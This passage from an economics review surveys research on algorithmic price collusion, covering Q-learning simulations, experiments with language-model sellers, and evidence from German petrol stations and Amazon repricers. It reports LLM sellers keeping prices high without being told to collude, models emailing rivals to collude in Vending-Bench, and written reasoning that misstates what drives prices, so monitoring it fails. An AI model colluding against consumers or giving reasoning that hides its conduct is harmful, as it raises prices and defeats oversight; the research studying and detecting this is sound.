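Punishment explains only part of the high prices in the middle column. Programs that took account of past prices but not future profits, and so could not be deterred by punishment, already reached a median of 8.75.

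Asker and colleagues doubt that firms would use software that learns only from the price it charged. Even a shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price has some idea of what would sell at another. In the 2022 experiment, they built one such assumption into the programs, that raising a price never increases sales. The median price set by programs without memory fell from 8.34 to 2.13, and the highest price in any run was 3.84.

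### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* by distinguishing genuine collusion, which rests on the threat of retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which sellers have not learned that undercutting would be profitable.

They traced the spurious kind to the inflated starting estimates that Asker and colleagues used to make their programs explore. In a similar market with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, they gave memoryless programs neutral starting estimates and had them explore at random. Prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With inflated estimates and no random exploration, prices stayed far above cost. Among programs that could remember past prices, those that explored at random charged competitive prices if impatient and earned more than 80% of monopoly profit if patient.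 Those with inflated estimates charged high prices even when they were too impatient for any threat of retaliation to matter.

The forced price cut distinguished the two kinds of program because patient programs that had explored at random punished it, while programs with inflated estimates did not if they had no memory or put almost no weight on the future.

The two teams still disagree about how much random exploration helps. As Asker and colleagues added more of it to their memoryless programs, the median price fell from about 8 to about 4, still twice the competitive price. The teams used different amounts of exploration, which may explain much of the difference in their results. On the settings each team reports, the memoryless programs in the 2023 reply tried each price at random roughly 170 times, while those of Asker and colleagues did so about 45 times at most and also kept their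 inflated starting estimates.

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have made a broader version of the criticism. They attribute "seemingly collusive outcomes" to a lack of exploration, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026). In later work with co-authors, they found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning and did not collude. The 2020 experiment provides some evidence against the first claim, because its collusion index tended to be highest when the programs explored extensively. More exploration also made the programs more likely to choose the best available response to each other. The second finding is harder to answer, because a firm has little reason to keep software that earns less. However, the 2023 reply cites work by Kevin Frick in which a more advanced type of algorithm learned genuine collusion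 much faster than Q-learning did, so the evidence on more advanced algorithms is mixed.

### Learners that become linked

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explained how memoryless programs can repeatedly return to high prices. They studied sellers with only two prices, which in the example market could be 1.47 and 1.93. Two sellers at 1.93 earn 0.34 each, and two at 1.47 earn 0.22 each. If only one charges 1.47, it earns 0.37 and the other earns 0.12, so a seller that considers only current profit should always choose the low price.

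Suppose both programs have learned this and now charge 1.47. Their estimates for the low price sink towards 0.22. They don't update their estimates for 1.93 while they aren't charging it, so those may still be 0.30 from an earlier period. When a program's estimate for the low price drops below 0.30, it switches to the high price. The two programs have similar histories, so they tend to switch at about the same time, and both then earn 0.34. Later one of them tries the low price again, and the cycle restarts.

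The programs' shared history has linked them statistically. An outsider would see the two prices rise and fall together without any change in cost or demand, and could easily take this for coordination. According to the 2023 reply, Banchio and Mantegazza showed that the link disappears if the programs explore more, start from neutral estimates or revise all their estimates at once.

Conjeaud and colleagues found that whether pricing programs learn to cooperate on high prices also depends on timing. In earlier simulations, sellers changed prices simultaneously or in strict alternation, whereas real shops often change them when stock runs low or website traffic jumps. (They call this asynchronous updating, but Asker and colleagues use that term for revising one estimate at a time.) In their model, each seller changes its price at random times, and a parameter sets how often the two sellers'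 changes coincide. When the changes never coincided, memoryless sellers earned roughly competitive profits. If one program returned to the high price, its rival was still at the low one, and the two could not return to high prices together. In one demonstration, two programs cooperated frequently for 100,000 simultaneous changes, then stopped doing so soon after the researchers made the timing independent.

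Programs with memory that observed the rival's current price kept a high collusion index and still punished price cuts when the timing was fully independent. Those that observed only the rival's average price since their own last change mostly stopped colluding. These results come from only ten runs for each degree of coincidence, so the exact levels are uncertain. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could publish average prices instead of current ones. They also use their findings to argue against rules like Western Australia's, which since 2001 has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day.

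### Could a firm's software learn this in practice?

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined whether Q-learning poses a real cartel risk. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that competition agencies do not yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or code them with collusive intent.

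Its first objection is that learning takes too long to matter to a firm. If a seller changed its price every five minutes, 850,000 periods would last about eight years. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged this problem in 2020, replying that prices start to rise long before learning ends and that firms can train software in a simulated market first. To test the second point, they paired trained programs with new partners. The index fell from 85% to about 20%, since each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The index then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but this recovery requires that the programs keep learning. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), which tests a way to detect collusion from a map of each policy's responses, repeated the exercise with frozen policies and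 found that the new pairs priced competitively.

The journal version also objects that the simulated rivals use the same algorithm, with the same settings and possible prices, and start at the same moment. It argues that this much uniformity suggests an explicit agreement. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how researchers set up the programs before learning begins. When it drops the usual assumption about this setup, it rarely finds all sellers earning more than the competitive profit. Rivals could restore those higher profits by buying the same pretrained program or agreeing on settings, but the paper notes that US regulators consider both to fall under existing law. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues varied the starting estimates, and the index stayed well above 70%. They did not test different types of algorithm against each other, and named this as an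 open question.

Den Boer and colleagues report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried earned more than Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues found that a rival could gain very little by exploiting their programs after the programs had finished learning. They did not establish how much a rival could gain during learning, which is when a firm would decide whether to keep the software.

### What an outsider could infer

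When two simulated sellers settle at a price of 1.78, the own-profit model implies a marginal cost of 1.35 and the joint-profit model implies 0.32. The true cost is 1. A regulator that knew the true cost could calculate that 1.78 would be each seller's best price in a single period if it valued its rival's profit at 0.64 times its own. That weight summarizes the sellers' conduct fairly well, but their actual objective gives the rival's profit no weight.

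Sellers with the same objective also reached very different prices. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the two sellers settled on a shared price in only 28% of sessions, and these prices ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. In 37% they settled on different prices, and in the rest they moved in cycles. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, found similar variety among sellers that take turns setting prices, and warns that averages hide it. Imperfect learning is not the only cause of this variety. Eschenbaum and Meylahn reduced the example market to three possible prices and counted 101 equilibria across different discount factors. The main outcome is the competitive price in 28 of them, the middle price in 48 and the joint-profit price in 25.

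Joint-profit maximisation poorly describes even the simulated sellers that colluded. When one seller had lower costs, joint profit would have been highest if that seller had expanded at the other's expense. Instead, the sellers divided the gains from collusion in favour of the less efficient one. A regulator that compared only the two standard models, competition and joint-profit maximisation, could reject the second and wrongly conclude that the sellers were competing.

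A seller's reaction to a price cut is more informative. Suppose two sellers each charge 1.93 and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single period. The table shows what the other seller would charge next under four explanations of the original price. The first row is from the 2020 experiment, and the others follow from the demand formula.

| Why the seller was charging 1.93 | Price after the rival's cut to 1.66 |
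|---|---|
| Learned policy that punishes price cuts, cost 1 | About 1.58, then a gradual return |
| Maximises own profit each period, cost 1.53 | 1.87 |
| Maximises joint profit each period, cost 1 | 1.86 |
| Frozen policy with no memory | 1.93 |

The regulator could recognise the punishing seller from this reaction without knowing anyone's costs, but would still need cost data or an instrument to tell the second explanation from the third. The return to the old price also helps identify the punishing seller. A seller with a cost of 1 that maximised its own profit each period would respond to a price of 1.66 with about 1.55, close to the punishing seller's response, but would then keep cutting its price towards 1.47.

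Sellers' reactions to price changes can also mislead. Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning sellers punish price rises as well as cuts, and Conjeaud and colleagues note that this happened even when prices had settled below the competitive level. According to the 2023 reply, collusion enforced in this way is still genuine, but the behaviour is puzzling. Because a program may react to any unfamiliar price, a regulator should also check how it responds to price rises. Conjeaud and colleagues also compared each reaction with those of programs that had barely begun to learn. When sellers saw only average prices and changed their own at independent times, the two sets of reactions were hard to tell apart.

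A rival's failure to react to a price cut does not rule out collusion either. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) shows that programs can learn to punish themselves. After such a program cuts its price, its own policy keeps its profits low for a while, whatever the rival does. A regulator watching only the rival would miss this, so it needs to follow both prices after a cut.

Outside a simulation, a seller may also cut its price for an innocent reason. Calvano and colleagues did not model lasting cost or demand changes that affect only one firm. They point out that if such changes occurred, a rival would have to judge whether a lower price reflected lower costs or an attempt to undercut. Changes that every seller can see are easier to interpret. Collusion theory predicts that prices will cycle as demand rises and falls, because undercutting is more tempting in a boom. The Q-learning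 sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reproduced these cycles. A regulator with good demand data could look for that pattern without waiting for a seller to cut its price.

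## Language models as sellers

Unlike a Q-learning seller, a seller built on a large language model receives its objective in words and has tendencies from its training. In an experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), every seller using Google's Gemini opened at 3.00 and every one using Anthropic's Claude opened at 2.50, before receiving any market data. Language models typically settle on a price within a few hundred periods, whereas Q-learning takes hundreds of thousands. They can also write out their reasoning before setting a price, so researchers can compare the stated reasons with the prices.

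### One objective in two wordings

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two sellers using OpenAI's GPT-4 in the example market for 300 periods. In each period, each seller received a prompt containing its marginal cost, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, its own past sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It had no other memory. The prompt did not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival was a computer, and the sellers could not exchange messages.

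Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different strategies. The researchers varied a few other lines. In the first version, they added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times.

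Both wordings led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods under the second wording. Under the first, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the joint-profit price of 1.93, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The hint about lower prices does not seem to have given the model new information. When asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the model answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either wording.

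If both sellers charge 1.69, a regulator that knows only the prices and the demand formula would conclude that they were competing and had somewhat high costs, because the own-profit model implies a marginal cost of 1.25 while the joint-profit model implies an impossible −0.29. If both charge 1.93, a regulator that also knew the true cost of 1 would conclude that they were maximising joint profit. In both cases, each seller was instructed to maximise its own long-run profit.

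Fish and colleagues also tried a third wording, which modified the second by stating that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. That should have made high prices harder to sustain, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the model's plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that played it down, led the model to write more about it.

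In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first wording with GPT-5.2, which also set high prices, averaging 1.79.

### Sellers with different patience or data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what happens when the two sellers differ. They used an open-source DeepSeek model in the same market and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. Their prompts stated a discount factor of 0.95 for a "patient" seller and 0 for a "myopic" one.

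They first worked out from theory which differences should matter. In their model, each seller chooses between a high price and the competitive price, and any price cut that the rival detects ends cooperation for good. A seller keeps to the high price only if its discount factor is at least

gain from undercutting / (gain from undercutting + chance of detection × loss from punishment).

Suppose the high price in the example market is 1.93 and the punishment price is 1.47. Undercutting gains a seller about 0.03 in one period, and punishment costs it about 0.115 in each later period. If the rival always detects a cut, undercutting is unprofitable for a seller with a discount factor of at least 0.21. If the rival detects only one cut in ten, the discount factor must be at least 0.72. A myopic seller always gains by undercutting, as does any seller whose rival cannot detect cuts.

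The experimental results were in the predicted direction. The last column below gives the marginal cost that a regulator would infer if both sellers charged the average price and the regulator assumed that each seller maximised its own profit.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Inferred cost (true cost 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 1.38 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 1.16 |
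| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 1.12 |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | About 0% | 1.00 |

The regulator would correctly infer that each seller was pursuing its own profit, but would mistake the effect of patience for higher costs. The smaller price rises are also harder to detect. If the regulator knew from invoices only that the cost was between 0.8 and 1.2, it could reject competitive pricing for the first pair but not for the second or third.

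Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as sellers are added. Three patient sellers reached 2.00, the price that maximizes their joint profit. Four averaged 1.63, and with five, prices never settled and ended at about 1.51. They report these last two prices as 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they measure both against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is about 1.33 with four sellers and 1.31 with five, so the gaps are closer to 23% and 15%.

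A smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, produced more extreme prices. Two patient sellers averaged 2.31, well above the joint-profit price of 1.93, and two myopic sellers averaged 1.05, barely above cost. Neither price serves the stated objective well. At 2.31, the own-profit model implies a cost of 2.01 and the joint-profit model 1.92, so a regulator would badly overestimate the cost with either model. Differences between the sellers again lowered prices, but only to 2.00 when patience differed and 2.09 when data access differed. Both are still above the joint-profit price, so collusion between these sellers does not look fragile.

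Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the two patient sellers' prices to 1.04. At that price, each earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so a firm would have little reason to keep the instruction.

### The same instruction, different models

Lee gave the same prompt to four models, each the cheapest from its provider, with reasoning set to the minimum. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods in a version of the example market where the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. Lee tested eleven mixes of models. Four mixes used one model for all the sellers, six used two models for two sellers each, and one used all four models. Lee ran each mix 20 times and calculated the collusion index over the last 50 periods.

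| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

The GPT sellers had the highest prices and the lowest profits. In 14 of their runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and many customers stopped buying. A regulator would infer fierce competition from the profits alone, but might suspect a cartel from the prices alone. Lee found no profit calculation in these sellers' plans, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices. Although the sellers had been told to maximise profit, their prices followed whichever seller had last changed its price.

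Runs of the same model differed widely, which is not visible in the averages. Four of the Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 31% across mixed markets and 40% in markets where all four sellers used the same model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The index reached 92% in markets of Gemini and Claude, the highest of any mix, but only 2% in markets with one seller of each model. Lee attributes this contrast mainly to Gemini's high opening price, since other models could settle near it if they, like Gemini, stopped adjusting their prices. On his main test, no individual mix had a significant effect after he corrected for testing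 seven mixes, so his explanation is plausible but not established.

When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The Gemini sellers had an index of 59% and the DeepSeek sellers 87%. A regulator might infer from the prices that the Gemini sellers valued their rivals' profits, since they kept a higher price while others took their customers, but they had the same instruction as every other seller. After period 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. A regulator looking for punishment, which exposed the colluding Q-learning sellers, would often find none here even though prices were high.

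The software around the model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where customers buy from whoever is cheaper. In one version, the model received the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. Two such sellers could keep prices well above cost. In another version, the model received a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to a list of prices every 25 periods, and the software drew prices using those probabilities. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. The versions differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate one cause, but it supports the paper's warning that auditing the prompt and the model is not enough.

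### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Fish and colleagues searched the plans that GPT-4 had written for mentions of price wars. They found only 239 among 88,419 sentences, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from the first wording, which had produced the higher prices.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned each run to an early period, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and asked it for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes cannot explain both results, so plans do influence prices. The effect in a single period is small, since even the second wording led to prices 0.22 above the competitive price, but it could build up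 over time.

The experiment shows that the model follows the plan it wrote in the previous period. That plan is part of the next prompt, so it works as an instruction the model has written for itself. The result does not show that the reasons the model gives for a price are the ones that produced that price.

Fish and colleagues found some support for the price-war explanation in the prices themselves. Under the first wording, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was about 0.01 lower in the next period. The response was weaker under the second wording. They describe this as consistent with reward and punishment. However, a seller with a cost of 1.53 that maximised its own profit each period would also lower its price, by about 0.02, if its rival cut from 1.93 to 1.83. The regression alone is therefore not enough to distinguish reward and punishment from this kind of profit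 maximisation.

In Lee's experiment, the models' vocabulary was a poor guide to their prices. Forms of "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 34% of DeepSeek's log entries, the highest share for any model, yet DeepSeek's markets had the lowest average price. GPT's markets had the highest average price, and the words appeared in only 0.1% of its entries. DeepSeek sellers described the price they settled on as tacit collusion even in the runs that ended near the competitive level. Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave, although any of them could have earned more by cutting its price. An investigator who searched these logs for incriminating words would have found some of the sellers with the lowest prices and missed those with the highest.

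*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared reasoning with behaviour more systematically, using nine models in markets of two and three sellers. For two sellers, a separate language model listed the causes and effects mentioned in each seller's reasoning, such as a rival's price affecting its own. Lee and Park then used statistical tests on the market data to find which of these quantities helped to predict others. They separately checked whether sellers that wrote about cooperating or competing priced accordingly.

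The written reasoning of the model with the most collusive prices was accurate about its cooperative intent but wrong about what its prices responded to. With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour better than any other model's did, but its prices were still above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning is not enough by itself to safeguard against collusion. Their three-seller test is lenient, however, because it counts a rival as part of a seller's reasoning if the reasoning mentions that rival in about 5 of 300 rounds. A high score therefore shows that the reasoning mentioned the right rivals, but not that it explained the prices correctly.

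A simple rule may describe a language model's pricing even when the model writes elaborate reasoning. Bichler and colleagues wrote a short search rule that accounts for how their summary-based sellers behaved. The rule keeps most of its previous price probabilities, shifts weight towards prices that recently earned more and rarely tries higher ones, without any reasoning about rivals. A regulator can best use written reasoning as a source of hypotheses to test against prices, and should give little weight to an absence of suspicious text.

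### Simulated businesses that can send messages

In longer simulations, models run whole businesses and can email each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) analyses Vending-Bench Arena, in which typically four models each operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each model starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees and is scored on its own profit. The analysis covers 20 runs, 13 models and 2,583 emails between models. The models were instructed to operate profitably, and a check of the 52 machine-readable instruction records found no terms related to collusion or deception.

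Fish and colleagues report that in a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, models used such emails to collude. A regulator with only the prices could not distinguish this from the silent coordination in the other experiments. The emails would provide the kind of evidence of agreement that regulators look for under competition law, but they would not show that the owner had asked for collusion.

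In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee supply chain, researchers gave two competing roasters the same revenue target and changed the model running one of them. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the model making a proposal and the model receiving it. A model's clean record against one rival is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave against another, even with the same instruction.

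## Evidence from markets where firms adopted pricing algorithms

In a real market, unlike in a simulation, outsiders often don't know which firms use pricing software. Economists who study its effects from public prices therefore have to detect it first. They can then compare prices before and after firms adopted it, or compare firms whose programs work at different speeds.

### Detecting pricing software from prices

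If a program follows a rival's price, the two prices move together. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, used this pattern to find the 500 or so Amazon sellers mentioned earlier. They recorded sellers' prices for popular products every 25 minutes during two periods in 2014 and 2015. For each product they chose a target, such as the lowest price or Amazon's own price, and looked for sellers whose prices tracked it. This method would miss a program that responded only to its own sales or to the time of day.

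Errors in price data can look like algorithmic pricing. When the researchers checked five products once a minute for three days, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Most of these changes were probably not real. Amazon's servers can take up to 15 minutes to all show a new price, so old prices kept briefly reappearing. The researchers tested this by listing products themselves and changing the prices at set times.

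The timing of price changes is also informative. In the 2021 draft of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay studied hourly prices for allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, without revealing which retailer did what. Two of the five changed prices at any hour of the week, one between 3 and 6 a.m., and two early on Sundays. In the three days after one of the Sunday retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for the same product 13% more often than it otherwise would have, and the second fastest did so 34% more often. This suggests that the fast retailers' software monitors rivals. It does not show whether the software follows or undercuts them, because the measure counts price increases and cuts alike.

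An outsider can sometimes recover a program's entire rule. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. The first set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the price eventually reached nearly $24 million. Anyone who recorded the two prices could have worked out both rules by division, but would still not have known what the second seller hoped to gain by charging 27% more than its rival.

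When price records begin before the software arrives, economists can look for the date a firm's pricing changed. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) took this approach with petrol stations. A structural break test estimates the date by comparing the data before and after each week and picking the week with the largest difference relative to the noise.

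### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these breaks in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how pricing software affected competition between German petrol stations. This market suits the purpose unusually well because stations must report every price change within a minute, and websites and apps publish the new price. Wholesale prices are also available, so the researchers could calculate each station's margin instead of inferring its marginal cost from a model of how firms compete.

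The 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers looked for breaks in three measures, which were the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time a station takes to respond to a rival. Stations with a break in the first measure went from about six price changes a day to nine. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its measures had breaks within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of the stations.

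Some of these may be coincidences. If every station had one break in each measure, at unrelated random weeks over the three years, about 15% of stations would qualify. The dates of the breaks are better evidence than the number of adopters. More than half fell in the spring or summer of 2017, when the trade press reported that the software was becoming available in Germany. But the researchers had no list of users to check against. A trade magazine had reported that one supplier, a2i Systems, was selling to German stations that summer, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. The study therefore counts a station as an "adopter" if its pricing changed in the way one would expect such software to change it.

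Adopters also differed from other stations before they adopted, as they were in denser areas and faced more competition. A simple comparison showed a negligible effect of adoption on margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but is unrelated to local conditions that might affect its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. Head offices can support new technology with training and subsidies, but are unlikely to base a national decision on conditions at one station. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to adopt. Using the instrument, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%.

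With an instrument, random errors in labelling adopters usually make this estimate too high, although the draft argues that missing some adopters would make it too low. Suppose a brand's decision to adopt really raises adoption among its stations by 50 percentage points and their average margin by 1 cent, which implies an effect of 2 cents per adopter. If labelling errors hide a fifth of the increase in adoption, the researchers see a rise of only 40 points and estimate an effect of 2.5 cents.

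The effect depended on local competition. Adopters with no competitor in their postcode showed no significant change in average margin, while those with competitors gained 0.9 cents. In postcodes with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. The table shows the estimated changes relative to markets with no adopter. Figures in brackets are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

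| Two-station markets | One station adopted | Both stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, cents per litre | (−0.8) | +3.2 |
| Margin in the first six months | (0.0) | (+0.6) |
| Margin after 7–12 months | (+0.1) | (+1.2) |
| Margin after more than a year | (−0.1) | +3.9 |
| Chance of following a rival's price cut within five minutes, percentage points | (−0.4) | +18 |
| Chance of following a rival's price rise within five minutes, percentage points | (+9) | (−11) |

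The rise of 3.2 cents is about 38% of the average margin in markets without adopters. Other versions of the study give somewhat different figures. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises a later version with four measures, including how strongly a station's prices respond to the weather and the price of crude oil. In that summary, the average effect of adoption is about 15%, and almost 40% in markets where all stations adopted. The announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 2021 estimate is about 10% to 66%, partly because both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets.

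### Why the comparison with local monopolies matters

A station with no local rival has nobody to collude with, but it can still benefit from software in other ways. If the programs had raised margins by predicting demand or tracking wholesale prices better, local monopolists should have gained too. The same applies to most other changes a brand might have made at the same time, such as new supply contracts. Two-station markets provide a similar check, because any benefit that doesn't depend on the rival also using a program should appear when only one station adopts.

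The monopoly comparison is weaker than it first appears. In the 2021 draft, the estimate for monopolists is 0.3 cents with a standard error of 0.5, so their true gain could easily be the same 0.9 cents that other adopters received. Postcodes are also only a rough guide to markets. About 94% of stations have a competitor within 5 kilometres, so many of the "monopolists" probably have rivals across the postcode boundary, although the researchers got similar results when they defined markets by a 1-kilometre radius. The comparison between one adopter and two is more convincing, because those estimates differ by 4 cents.

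A rise in margins that occurs only when both firms adopt pricing algorithms could have several causes besides collusion. Both programs might misjudge demand, as in the "collusion by mistake" described earlier. According to the draft, margins would then have been high immediately and fallen as the programs learned, but they rose only after about a year. Brown and MacKay suggest that two programs that react automatically to each other's prices might also keep prices high without a punishment scheme. Assad and colleagues tested one prediction of this theory, that prices rise when only one firm has the better technology, and found no such rise. That result does not rule out the same mechanism when both firms have the technology.

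Both stations might also have used the same supplier, which could have passed information between them. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software, because nobody outside the industry knows which station uses which program. Harrington (2024) proposes a test for whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt a third party's algorithm. If they did, adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters; otherwise it should not. German margins rose when a second station adopted, but programs bought independently could produce the same pattern if they learned to respond to each other, so the test would not settle this case.

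Assad and colleagues interpret the delay before margins rose as a sign of learning. They note that the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues earned about the same profits throughout their first 500,000 periods, which would take about a year at one period per minute. But a station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year. If the software was learning, it either learned from far fewer price changes than the simulated Q-learning sellers did or had already trained on past data. Prices can also rise slowly without pricing software. In their draft, Assad and colleagues cite research showing that vitamin cartels in the 1990s took several years to raise their prices.

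The stations' reactions provide more direct evidence of conduct. After both had adopted, each was more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its price rises. The study identifies adopters partly by their faster responses, so some increase in quick matching is built into the finding, but the difference between cuts and rises is not. The station that usually charged more also stopped undercutting the other, which it had done on about three days a month. Undercutting gains a station almost nothing if its rival matches every cut within minutes, whether the rival's software learned to punish price cuts or was instructed to match any lower price.

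### High prices from differences in speed

Brown and MacKay explain how software can raise prices without learning or collusion. Suppose one seller in the example market sets its price once a week, and the other can respond within the hour with its most profitable price. If the slower seller cuts its price, the faster one will cut too, so the slower seller gains few customers. The slower seller therefore does best by charging more than the competitive price of 1.47, and the faster one then undercuts it.

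| | Both set prices at once | Slower seller | Faster seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| Profit per potential customer | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Cost a regulator would infer (true cost 1) | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the regulator knows the demand formula and assumes that each seller maximises its own profit given the other's current price. The regulator would estimate the faster seller's cost correctly but overestimate the slower seller's. Both sellers are maximising their own profit, but the slower one takes into account how its rival will react.

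If the faster seller copied the other's price, prices would be higher still. The slower seller could no longer win or lose customers to its rival by changing its price, so it would charge 1.93, the price that maximizes joint profit. The faster seller would earn 0.34, more than the 0.29 it gets by undercutting. Brown and MacKay prove more generally that rules this simple can support fully collusive prices. They also show that the competitive price cannot be the equilibrium if any firm's algorithm depends on a rival's price.

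The allergy drug data fit the theory. Compared with the fastest retailer, prices for identical products were about 7% higher at the second fastest, 10% higher at the retailer that updated daily, and 28% and 33% higher at the two that updated weekly. But differences in speed may not be the cause. Customers of the slower retailers might compare prices less, or those retailers might have higher costs. The data also don't cover the period before the retailers adopted the software. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data and estimated that average prices were 5% higher than if all five retailers had set prices simultaneously, though this estimate depends on the model being correct.

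*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) concludes that regulators have focused too narrowly on collusion, because a single firm with a superior algorithm can trigger price increases in a competitive market.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

Sellers can also use rules designed to lead prices upward. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines what happened when Amazon merchants started using repricing tools. At first, the merchants cut their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. Suppliers of the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price to induce competitors to follow. When a merchant adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

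Prices in these markets move in cycles in which the merchants' programs undercut each other until a reset raises the price. In the model that Musolff found fit best, merchants choose a pricing rule and let it set prices, and the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Such cycles were still rare in the data.

A before-and-after comparison of prices could easily miss these effects. Musolff's two estimates come from different sets of markets, but a market that went through both changes would end within 1% of its original price. The resets are easier to see, because the price jumps at regular intervals without any change in cost. They are also better evidence of intent than a high price alone, since someone designed the rule to persuade rivals to raise their prices. A merchant could still use such a rule purely to increase its own profit.

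Investigators could change prices themselves instead of waiting for merchants to do so. Bramante (2024) designed a repricing program and used it in an experiment on Amazon to assess how commercial repricers affect competition. An investigator could use a similar program to cut a price in a real market and record how rivals' software responds, much as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulation.

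More recent work suggests that the effect of algorithms also depends on how people shop. Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) uses simulations and a large set of Amazon data to study sellers whose algorithms choose both prices and advertising. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that prices rise above the competitive level when shoppers compare many products, as they tend to for electronics. When shoppers mostly buy from the first few results, as with toothpaste, advertising matters more and prices need not rise. Sellers that coordinate to bid less for advertising have lower costs and can charge less, so a regulator that searched only for high prices would miss the coordination.

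### Screening markets for cartels

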